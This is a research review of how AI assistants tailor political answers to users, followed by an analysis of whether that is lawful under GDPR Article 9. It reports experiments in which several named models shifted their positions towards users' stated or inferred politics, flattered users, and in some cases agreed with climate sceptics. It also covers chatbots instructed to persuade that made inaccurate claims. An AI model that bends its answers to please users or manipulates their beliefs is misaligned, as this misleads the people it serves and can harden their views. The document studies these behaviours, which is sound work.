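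Timoneda sorts the systems into five types. A fixed-position system answers most users and gives them all the same answer, while an engager also answers most users but adapts its answers to them. An abstainer takes a position with almost nobody. A selective abstainer takes a position with some political groups much more than others. A conditional engager rarely takes a position, but follows the user's views when it does. An average score can hide these differences. An engager that gives liberals a 9 and conservatives a 1 has an average of 5, and so does an abstainer whose refusals count as 5.

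| System | Abortion answers refused | Lowest and highest average position across user groups | Type on abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | Engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 92% | Moderate, from few answers | Selective abstainer |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | Conditional engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | Conditional engager |
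| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | Conditional engager |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 100% | None | Abstainer |

GPT's answers to strong liberals supported legal abortion in nearly all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives proposed a compromise. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. The positions it gave strong conservatives were a mix of conservative and liberal, so it was not simply agreeing with them. Grok gave conservatives strongly anti-abortion answers and gave liberals answers near the middle.

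The evidence is much stronger for some of these systems than for others. Only 65 of Claude's answers and 122 of Grok's took a position on abortion, and the users who received those answers may not be typical. In the strictest check, Timoneda gave every refusal the score that would most weaken the pattern, and among the abortion results only GPT's held. In a milder check, all of them held except Claude's. It is fairly safe to say that GPT adapted its position and that Claude answered one group more often than the rest, but it is uncertain whether Claude also adapted its position.

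DeepSeek and Mistral declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but they had already expressed views when replying to the user's earlier statements. By the user's last statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, while Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. An inspector who looked only at the final answers would have missed most of the political conditioning in these two systems. Timoneda added this analysis after registering the plan, so it deserves a little less weight.

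A system could also be one type on abortion and another on Catalan independence. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96 percent of the time, with no difference between unionists and supporters of independence. DeepSeek was an engager on this topic but a different type on abortion.

The climate results are the most relevant to a rule about facts. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and non-sceptics almost exactly the same answer, in line with the scientific consensus. Grok scored 9.64 out of 10 when it had no information about the user and 6.78 with strong sceptics. It usually accepted that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, and in roughly a quarter of its answers to sceptics it agreed with them outright. Gemma stayed close to the consensus when it took a position, but it took one in only 52 to 58 percent of its answers to sceptics, compared with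 at least 96 percent for other users. All six systems gave Nazi sympathisers the same condemnation of Nazism as they gave everyone else.

The pizza question tested whether the systems could adapt to users at all. All six moved towards the user's taste, including those that held back on abortion. Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy and not a missing ability. The experiment is better evidence that the systems have the ability than that their restraint is a policy, because the restraint could also be an unintended by-product of training. Still, it shows that a system can adapt freely on one subject and hold steady on another, so a developer may be able to reduce political conditioning without removing every other kind of personalisation.

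After the abortion questions, the scripted user asked whether people should have free access to guns, which hadn't come up before, to test whether a system would use a guess about the user's wider politics. Grok's answers on guns followed the user's views on abortion. Four of the other five systems didn't show this pattern, and the fifth, Gemma, couldn't be tested because it refused every gun question.

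All the systems could have guessed the user's politics. Just before the gun question, the user had asked to be placed on a scale from conservative to liberal, and every system put the groups in the right order. That request should have made the user's politics more prominent and a tailored answer more likely, so the lack of any effect in most systems is somewhat reassuring. But the experiment tested only one pair of subjects. A system that doesn't change its answer about guns based on what the user said about abortion might still change its answer about rent control based on what the user said about hunting licences.

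The two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems tested. Timoneda repeated the analysis with each judge alone and got the same main results. A human coder's scores for 700 answers agreed reasonably well with the judges' scores (a correlation of 0.74). Timoneda accessed the closed models through the companies' interfaces for programmers. The consumer apps add their own standing instructions and memory, so their users may get different answers.

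### What models pick up from ordinary chats

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations rather than scripts that make users talk about politics. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask, including coursework, recipes, travel and statistics, and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave each student's history to two models and asked them to describe that student's political views.

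The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45 percent, even though the chats were mostly about other things. These figures may slightly overstate the descriptions' accuracy, since people often recognise themselves in vague descriptions.

Next, each model explained a possible government policy on subjects such as abortion, taxes and immigration, once with the student's history and once without it. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a four-point scale. Having the history made no significant difference on average, but where the model had described the student's politics very accurately, the explanation came a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than where the model couldn't infer them.

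This study is the best evidence so far on the inferred case, and it suggests a modest effect that depends on how good the guess is. If models get better at guessing, the effect could grow. But the sample was small, and the same students rated both the guesses and the explanations. A student who generously rated everything written from their own history would have strengthened the link between the two ratings.

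The format of the stored information may also matter. In another part of the study, Jain and colleagues asked models for advice about personal conflicts in which the user was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to point this out 12 percentage points more often with the full chat history than with no history, and 45 points more often with a short memory profile made from the same chats. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. The prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalise its answer, so the profile itself may not account for the whole increase. Jain and colleagues did not test memory profiles on political questions.

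Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave ChatGPT information about users with different political leanings through its own memory and custom instructions. From each persona's account, they asked for three things that would improve America. With custom instructions, ChatGPT suggested finishing physical barriers at the border and enforcing immigration law to the Republican-leaning persona, and electoral reform and clean energy to the Democratic-leaning one. With memory, its answer to the Republican-leaning persona was milder and emphasised local businesses and shared American values. Its answers on the effects of climate change were all about the same, and its choice of news stories had no connection with the persona.

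They also counted the distinct words each pair of answers shared, with less clear results. The two Democratic-leaning versions, one using memory and one using custom instructions, had an average overlap of 0.30. The two Republican-leaning versions overlapped by only 0.23, slightly less than the 0.24 between the Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning answers from memory. So the evidence for conditioning rests on the researchers' reading of the answers.

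### Which users get more agreement

The studies seem to conflict on which side the models favour. Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservatives changed the models' answers far more than progressives did. Timoneda found that most systems sided more readily with liberals while users were describing their views on abortion.

Much of the disagreement comes from which starting point researchers use. GPT-5.5 averaged 6.79 on abortion when it had no information about the user. Its average rose by about 1.6 points for strong liberals and fell by about 2 for strong conservatives. This comparison is rough because the later averages include answers given under pressure. GPT-5.5 moved slightly further from its usual answer for conservatives, but relative to the middle of the scale, it clearly agreed with liberals and gave conservatives a compromise. A law against unequal treatment would have to specify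 which measure to use, since a company could pass one test and fail the other.

When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed the wording or assumptions of their questions, the versions associated with the more liberal side moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline, while the opposite versions moved them only 0.23. This is the reverse of the pattern in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, and measurement doesn't fully explain the difference. Macmillan-Scott's team changed the question, while Törnberg and Schimmel changed who was asking, so the two results could both be right.

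Refusals also varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to give a usable answer more often when the biography described a conservative. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral also refused conservatives slightly more often, while Claude refused them less often.

The side a model favours can also change with a new release. Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. When Grok 3 took a position, it agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but no longer agreed with liberals. With refusals scored at 5, the overall average was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, so a test that reported only the average would have shown little change. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether the company intended this. Grok 3 is no longer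 available, so the earlier test cannot be repeated.

Developers have replaced many of the other models in these experiments too. Among the more recent models tested by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had the smallest gaps between their answers to liberal and conservative users, but both models' answers still moved towards the user's stated politics.

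## What tailored political answers do to people

A tailored answer could affect a user in two ways. A campaign's chatbot might use what it knows about a voter to argue more persuasively for the campaign's position. An ordinary assistant might adopt the user's position, which could make the user more extreme or more certain. Researchers have mostly tested these effects separately, and finding that tailoring makes a campaign's arguments only slightly more persuasive wouldn't rule out a large effect from assistants agreeing with users.

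### Whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

Political microtargeting assumes that different people respond to different arguments. Language models made this easy to test, because they can write a separate message for every reader. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that messages ChatGPT matched to people's personality, political orientation and other traits worked in marketing, politics and health. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that microtargeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

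*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to move them towards a set position, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

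Some of the models received information about the participant. In the simplest version, the prompt contained the participant's first rating and their explanation of it. In the more complex versions, the researchers also used nine demographic and political details, including party, to train the model or a second program that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies. Overall, tailoring added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so tailoring contributed about a twentieth of that.

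Other changes affected persuasion much more. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Two releases of GPT-4o, probably about equal in size but with different later training, differed by 3.50 points. Telling the model to put the argument in terms of the listener's values, a technique called moral reframing, did worse than the plain instruction. This fits poorly with the theory behind microtargeting, since tailored messages are supposed to be good at appealing to the listener's values.

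*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with real candidates. Before Poland's 2025 presidential election, 2,118 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. When the chatbots used facts and tailored their arguments, the two groups ended up 9.9 points apart in candidate preference, after adjusting for their initial preferences. The gap was 7.7 points smaller without facts and 1.6 points smaller without tailoring. Chance could easily produce the 1.6-point difference, but the data are also compatible with tailoring adding as much as six points.

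Tailoring may have had more effect on turnout. Trzaskowski's supporters said they were 4.4 points more likely to vote after talking with a tailored chatbot that backed him than after talking with one that backed Nawrocki. This difference disappeared when the chatbots didn't tailor their arguments, and Nawrocki's supporters showed no such pattern. Lin and colleagues tested many combinations of candidate, strategy and outcome, so a single positive result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

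*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a well-known experiment, reports a much larger effect, but it combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. In the experiment, 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 percent higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a person without it.

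Measuring the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference, but it contained a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) estimates that the data raised the odds by 48.7 percent, with a confidence interval from -2.9 to +127.6 percent. Tailoring could therefore have made no difference in this experiment or more than doubled the odds.

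### Why the results on tailoring differ

An interval that wide also includes effects as small as those Hackenburg and colleagues found, so the two experiments don't really conflict. Salvi and colleagues ran only 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, too few to detect a small effect. They also assigned each participant a side to defend, which could differ from the participant's own view.

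Researchers have also measured different outcomes. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive a message seemed, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people's opinions changed. People can find a tailored message persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on their decisions to donate.

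What counts as "untailored" also depends on the format. A leaflet is the same for everyone, but even an "untailored" chatbot responds to what people tell it. If a voter mentions that their rent has doubled, the chatbot can build its next argument around that. Experiments with conversations therefore measure only the added effect of giving the model information about the person in advance. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that tailoring might help more in a conversation than in a single message. The small gains in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations are evidence against this, at least for the kinds of information they used.

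In the sponsored case, then, taking away the campaign's data about its visitors would leave most of the chatbot's considerable persuasive power intact. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations in the American part of Lin and colleagues' research moved candidate preference by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI can also change what people do politically. However, people in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, and paid participants finish conversations that voters at home might close.

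A regulator worried about persuasion might do better to look at accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer release of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that 29.7 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

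In these experiments, the researchers fixed the position in advance and varied how the model argued for it. A campaign could also use political data to decide which voters to contact, or to tell left-wing and right-wing visitors different things about what the party stands for. A small benefit from tailored arguments doesn't show how well those tactics would work.

### Whether agreement hardens views

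In the remembered and inferred cases, the assistant is not trying to persuade users of a position, and the danger is that it reinforces what they already think. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, using three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, another with a version instructed to question them, and a third with the ordinary model. The fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

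People who talked with the agreeable chatbots became more extreme and more certain, while those who talked with the disagreeable ones became less so. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarizes the research and reports that the ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes. The experiments show what can happen when someone tells a chatbot to agree, as a sponsor might. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary assistant that leans towards its user without being told to.

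In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some chatbots give facts that supported or challenged the participant's view, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. It was the one-sided facts that made people more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar result for ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The slant of the information strongly affected participants' attitudes, and a flattering tone mattered less. This evidence suggests that a rule about facts would address more of the harm than a rule about tone, even if users complain more about the tone.

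One-sided facts can mislead even a careful person. Someone trying to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 might guess "even numbers going up" when the rule is really "any numbers going up". If an assistant offers 8, 10, 12 as another example, the example is accurate but fits both rules, so the person becomes more confident without getting closer to the answer. The sequence 3, 7, 20 would expose the mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models this mathematically as an assistant drawing its examples from what the user's hypothesis predicts instead of from what the true process produces. In a rule-finding experiment, people who used GPT with its default behaviour became somewhat more confident over three rounds. Similarly, a conservative who hears only about cities where rent control reduced building could reason perfectly well and still end up too sure.

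Whether this happens in practice depends on how one-sided the assistant is. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including dividing money, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked with a chatbot or decided alone. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out people's choices are). Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people apart.

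Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people enough information they hadn't considered to outweigh its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were more accurate. When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more agreeable, most of the moderating effect disappeared, so sycophancy did push people towards their initial leaning, as Rathje and colleagues would predict. Even then, people didn't end up further apart than those who had decided alone.

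The difference may come from the subjects. Few people have gone over the arguments about how to forecast a share price, so even a slanted conversation teaches them something. But most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control, so an assistant that repeats their side's arguments gives them less new information to offset the slant. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require trying the same chatbots on both kinds of subject. For now, Conlon and Schwardmann's average is a poor guide to the most divisive issues.

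Agreement may also affect how people feel about the other party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The chatbot's stance made no measurable difference to participants' own positions. But compared with an agreeing chatbot from their own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 5.3 points, and a disagreeing chatbot from their own party reduced it by 3.1 points. Almost all of these differences had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

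This suggests that an assistant that sounds like a fellow partisan and always agrees misses a chance to reduce hostility. It doesn't show that such an assistant increases hostility, because Kim and colleagues had no control group that skipped the conversation.

These political experiments all used short conversations, but the worry about memory is that small effects could build up over months. The nearest evidence comes from a study of relationship advice, in which Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people consult a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had a profile from a questionnaire, and some had neither. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. The kind of personalisation did affect how much people told the chatbot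 and how they took its advice. Frequent use could also matter more than stored opinions in political conversations, but a five-day study of relationship advice can't establish that.

Outside politics, one conversation can do some harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people's conflicts with others in three experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). Participants who talked with a sycophantic chatbot were less likely to apologise or make amends, according to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026).

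### Correcting false beliefs

The fall in conspiracy beliefs that Timoneda cites comes from an experiment by Costello and colleagues. Participants stated a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo answered it over three rounds. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, calls the effect large compared with other attempts to change such beliefs, which mostly fail. It also notes that the experiment had no human persuaders for comparison, so a patient and well-informed person might have done as well.

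Another experiment suggests that an assistant can make such corrections without knowing the user's party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people who held a misconception about economic policy talked with ChatGPT for three rounds. According to the published version, the model received the question, the possible answers, the participant's answer and a general instruction to argue for the consensus among economists. The researchers didn't tell it which party the participant supported.

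However, this kind of correction depends on trust. ChatGPT was 28 percent less persuasive when the researchers told participants beforehand that it was biased against their party. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased. An assistant that corrects users therefore risks looking partisan. A rule requiring uniform answers would help only if voters of both parties accepted those answers as fair.

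A law could preserve such corrections by letting an assistant respond to any factual claim the user makes in the same conversation, even a politically charged one. This exception would cover both experiments, but not an assistant that stored the claim and used it months later to answer an unrelated question. The exception would also need to require accuracy, because a model can use the same techniques to instill false beliefs as to correct them.

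### What people choose

If users strongly prefer agreement, companies have a commercial reason to supply it, and users have a reason to avoid assistants that don't. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose agreeable chatbots over ones that challenged their beliefs. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study were also less satisfied with conversations that defied their expectations, even though the discussion was as good or better.

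But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Rathje and colleagues had compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that set out to disagree, while Conlon and Schwardmann's alternative was mildly agreeable and informative. People seem to dislike both constant contradiction and obvious flattery. Together with the high ratings that Stray and colleagues found for two-sided answers, this suggests that a company could stop tailoring without losing many users, provided its assistant didn't argue with everyone.

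People who choose an agreeable chatbot have not necessarily consented to the use of their political opinions. Someone may enjoy an answer against rent control without knowing that the assistant inferred their politics from a question about a hunting licence and tailored the answer to match. To find out whether people want this, a survey would have to describe it to them and ask about it separately from tailoring that they request. A general question about "personalised" or "relevant" answers would mix the two.

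## GDPR Article 9 and political opinions

Under European law, whether an AI system's use of a person's political opinions to answer them is lawful can depend on whether they agreed to that use, and enjoying the answer is not the same as agreeing. Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, along with data on health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Article 9(2) lists ten exceptions. The prohibition also covers American and Chinese companies when they offer a service to people in the EU.

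Article 9 doesn't mention AI and has no rule on what an assistant may say about policy issues. To apply it to an AI system that conditions answers on users' political opinions, a regulator has to establish that someone processed personal data, that the data revealed a political opinion, and who the controller was. The controller needs both a lawful basis under Article 6, which covers all personal data, and one of the exceptions in Article 9(2).

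### When data reveal a political opinion

A chat that a company links to a user's account is personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam candidate's script, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person, so a guess that a user is conservative would qualify even if it were wrong. A chat without an account may also be personal data if the company can single out the user through an IP address or a cookie.

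The message "I'm a conservative" plainly reveals a user's political opinion, but it is less clear whether a question about a hunting licence does. The Court of Justice, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has addressed such indirect evidence in four rulings, none of which concerned an AI assistant.

In C-184/20 (*OT*, 2022), Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The form included the name of the person's spouse or partner, from which a reader can often infer the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that this made the name sensitive data, because Article 9 covers data that can reveal a protected characteristic indirectly, through comparison or deduction. A company that runs an AI assistant therefore can't avoid Article 9 just because the user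 never named a party.

C-252/21 (*Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, 2023) began when Germany's competition authority barred Meta from linking Facebook accounts to records of users' activity on other websites and apps without the users' consent. The German court gave political parties' websites as one example of such sites. The Court of Justice held that collecting these records and linking them to an account counts as processing sensitive data if the records can reveal a protected characteristic. This applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to find it out.

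So a company could not defend itself by showing that the model's inference about a user's politics was wrong or unintended. This helps regulators a good deal, because outsiders usually can't tell a deliberate rule from a by-product of training. The Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. Most people's chat histories probably contain such a mix.

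In C-21/23 (*Lindenapotheke*, 2024), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, thought any conclusion about the customers' health would be too hypothetical for the order details to count as health data, since customers might have been buying for a relative. The Court disagreed and treated the details as health data even though there was only some probability that the medicine was for the customer. If the same reasoning applies to politics, pointing out that many conservatives rent and many hunters vote Green does not by itself show that data about renting or hunting falls outside Article 9. But the Court didn't say how probable the inference has to be, and a medicine is usually better evidence of an illness than a hunting licence is of how someone votes.

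C-446/21 (*Schrems v Meta*, 2024) also limits how much data a company may pool. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, received adverts aimed at gay men although he had not put his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. He also saw an advert about an Austrian politician because Meta's analysis had found similarities between him and users who liked that politician. The Court relied on data minimisation, the principle that a controller should use no more personal data than its purpose requires. It held that a platform may not use all the data it has obtained about a person for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. Data minimisation also applies to assistants, so a company would struggle to justify keeping every political remark indefinitely in case it proves useful.

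### A guess that nobody stores

When a user mentions a hunting licence and the "death tax", the model may in effect guess that the user is conservative. But no one reads the model's calculations, and the software may never save the guess, so it is unclear whether the company has processed data revealing a political opinion.

On one reading, the company has processed data revealing the user's political opinions even if the system's guess is never stored. Article 4 defines processing as any operation on personal data, and its examples include "use" as well as storage. The regulator may not need to find a guess, because the chat is itself personal data and the company certainly uses it. After *Lindenapotheke*, it may be enough that someone could deduce the user's politics from the chat with some probability. Timoneda's experiment suggests that this is often possible, since all six systems put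 the scripted users in the right political order when asked. After *Meta*, the company can't object that it had no interest in the user's politics.

The argument for the opposite reading is that this one would prohibit too much. Almost any chat supports some guess about politics, whether it concerns pickup trucks, vegan recipes or a church fair. If that were enough, an assistant would need an Article 9 exception for nearly every conversation, and so would an email provider. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has tried to avoid this result. Its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* accepts that a single record of a visit to a place typically visited by people of a certain religion is generally not sensitive data. The record can become sensitive because of its context, the data it is combined with or the purpose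 it is used for. The Board also says that inferring how someone is likely to vote from their visit to a page with liberal opinions produces sensitive data.

In *Using special categories of data for training LLMs*, the lawyers Moerel and Storm make an argument about training data that could also support the narrower reading. They rely on *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), where the Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies to a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A search engine doesn't have to check every page for sensitive data in advance, but it must do so when someone asks it to remove a link. Similarly, a company might say that it can't inspect every calculation for traces of politics but will act on complaints.

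The comparison works less well for a private chat. In *GC*, other people had already published the pages, whereas an assistant company collects the chat directly from the user. Moerel and Storm themselves think the law should distinguish public figures from everyone else, and most users are not public figures. The Court was also stricter in *Russmedia* (2025), where it required the operator of an online marketplace to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them. That case concerned a fake advert that presented a woman as offering sexual services.

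Moerel and Storm also mention that the Hamburg and Danish regulators do not think language models contain personal data. That view concerns what a model retains from training. The user's remark about the death tax is in the text of the current chat, so the regulators' view doesn't settle whether the remark is personal data.

The broader reading fits the Court's language better, at least when a chat contains several political clues that point the same way. For a single phrase, the narrower reading seems more plausible. A court could also consider how the system used the clue. Using a remark about hunting to explain the licence form has nothing to do with politics, but using it to choose a side on rent control treats it as evidence of a political opinion. *Meta* doesn't rule out this distinction, because the Court said only that it is irrelevant whether a company aims to obtain sensitive information.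 It didn't say the same about how the company uses that information. Until a court decides, a company and a regulator could each defend their own reading in good faith.

### The controller and its ordinary legal basis

The company that runs the assistant is normally the controller, since it decides whether the assistant has a memory and what to do with it. The GDPR does not apply to people's purely personal activities, so users who type in their own opinions don't take on the company's duties. In its 2024 report on ChatGPT, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board said that a company can't shift its responsibility to users by saying in its terms that they are answerable for what they type.

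When a party builds a chatbot on another company's model, the party is a controller because it chooses the purpose. If the supplier only follows the party's instructions, it is a processor, meaning it handles data on the controller's behalf. If it also uses the chats to improve its own models, it is a controller for that use. The party can't avoid responsibility by never looking at the data. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court held that the operator of a Facebook page shared responsibility with Facebook for visitors' data, although it received only anonymous statistics.

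The controller then needs a basis under Article 6. Besides consent, the realistic options are that the processing is necessary for a contract with the user or for a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not override. The contract basis is narrow. In *Meta*, the Court required processing to be objectively indispensable to the service and doubted that personalising content on a social network met that test, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. An assistant has to read a question about rent control to answer it, but it doesn't have to take the user's side.

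Legitimate interest is more flexible. The Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models accepts that developing a conversational assistant can be such an interest, though it does not analyse sensitive data. The company must still show that it needs the data and that its interest passes a balancing test, which includes what users reasonably expect. Someone who once got help with a letter to a newspaper probably doesn't expect the letter to affect an answer months later.

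A company with a good argument under Article 6 still needs an exception under Article 9, as the Court confirmed in a 2023 ruling on health data (C-667/21). Article 9(2) has no general exception for contracts or for a company's legitimate interests. In practice, this leaves most assistant companies with two possible exceptions, one for explicit consent and one for data that the person has "manifestly made public".

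### Why typing an opinion is probably neither

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company must be able to prove it. For sensitive data it must also be explicit, which the Data Protection Board takes to mean an express statement of consent. A user who says "I'm a conservative" has not expressly agreed that the company may keep this fact and use it in later answers, and may not know that the company uses it this way.

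A direct request to take the user's politics into account is different. The Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* gives the example of an airline passenger who needs help because of a disability. The airline may ask for explicit consent to use the health information needed to arrange that help, and the consent can still be freely given because the passenger can book the flight without the extra service. A user who says "I'm a conservative, so answer with that in mind" is in a similar position. They name the data and the purpose, and can get an ordinary answer by leaving that sentence out. The chat records what they agreed to. A cautious company would still explain, before or during the chat, who is using the information and how to withdraw consent.

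Claude's separate switch for storing sensitive subjects, which is off by default, comes closer to explicit consent than a memory that starts switched on. But the switch covers health and religion as well as politics, and agreeing to storage isn't obviously agreeing to get a different answer on rent control because of one's politics. A valid request for consent would have to name that use. The company would also have to let users refuse and keep using the assistant, since the Court held in *Meta* that people must be free to decline unnecessary processing without giving up the whole service.

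Read literally, Article 9 poses a problem even for an assistant that doesn't condition its answers on users' political opinions. If a user wants help with a letter about their party, the software has to process a political opinion to write it. A court could treat the request as consent, but it is unsettled whether an ordinary request is explicit enough. This is another reason to expect courts to look for a distinction between carrying out a task that involves an opinion and reusing the opinion for something else.

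The exception for public data does not cover a private chat, because the chat has no public audience. In *Meta*, the Court limited the exception to people who intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Clicking "Like" counts only if the user has knowingly chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people. A user who posts a chat on an open website may well have made that chat public, but not the rest of their history.

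Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion that was open to the public and streamed online. The Court accepted that he might have made that fact public, but held that this didn't allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation for personalised advertising. Likewise, an assistant may be able to use the public fact that a user is a Green councillor, but this doesn't allow it to search the councillor's private chats for further evidence of their views.

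Moerel and Storm think regulators apply these two exceptions too strictly to training data, because companies can't ask everyone named on a web page for consent. That problem hardly arises when an assistant conditions its answers on a user's political opinions, because the company can ask the user directly.

### The test applied to rent control

| Case | Does Article 9 apply? | Available exception | Probable result |
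|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Yes, if users give their own opinion | Explicit consent for that answer | Lawful, with a clear explanation |
| Remembered | Yes | Explicit consent to storage and reuse | Unlawful without a specific opt-in |
| Inferred | Probably, if several clues point one way; unclear for one phrase | Explicit consent to political guesses | Unlawful without consent, if Article 9 applies |
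| Sponsored | Yes, if the argument varies with the visitor's politics | Explicit consent, or a narrow one for a party's own members and contacts | Unlawful for most visitors without consent |

When the tenants' organiser asks for "the conservative reading", the request doesn't show that the organiser is conservative, just as the pharmacy orders didn't show that the customers were ill. On a strict view, the request could still reveal a political opinion with some probability. This matters little for the answer itself, which the organiser asked for, but it matters more if the software stores "interested in conservative arguments" and uses the note later.

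When the system remembers an opinion the user stated, the company can't dispute that the data are political. It also has a problem with purpose limitation, the rule that a controller may not use data in a way incompatible with the reason for collecting them. Helping with one letter is a narrow purpose. The company could define the purpose as "personalising all future answers" from the start, but it would have to explain that to users clearly enough for their consent to cover it.

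A company could also get consent for inferred political opinions. Before inferring anything, it could show users a screen asking whether it may infer their political views and use them in answers. Few companies would want to show that screen, and it wouldn't protect users who decline if a loaded phrase could still shift the answer.

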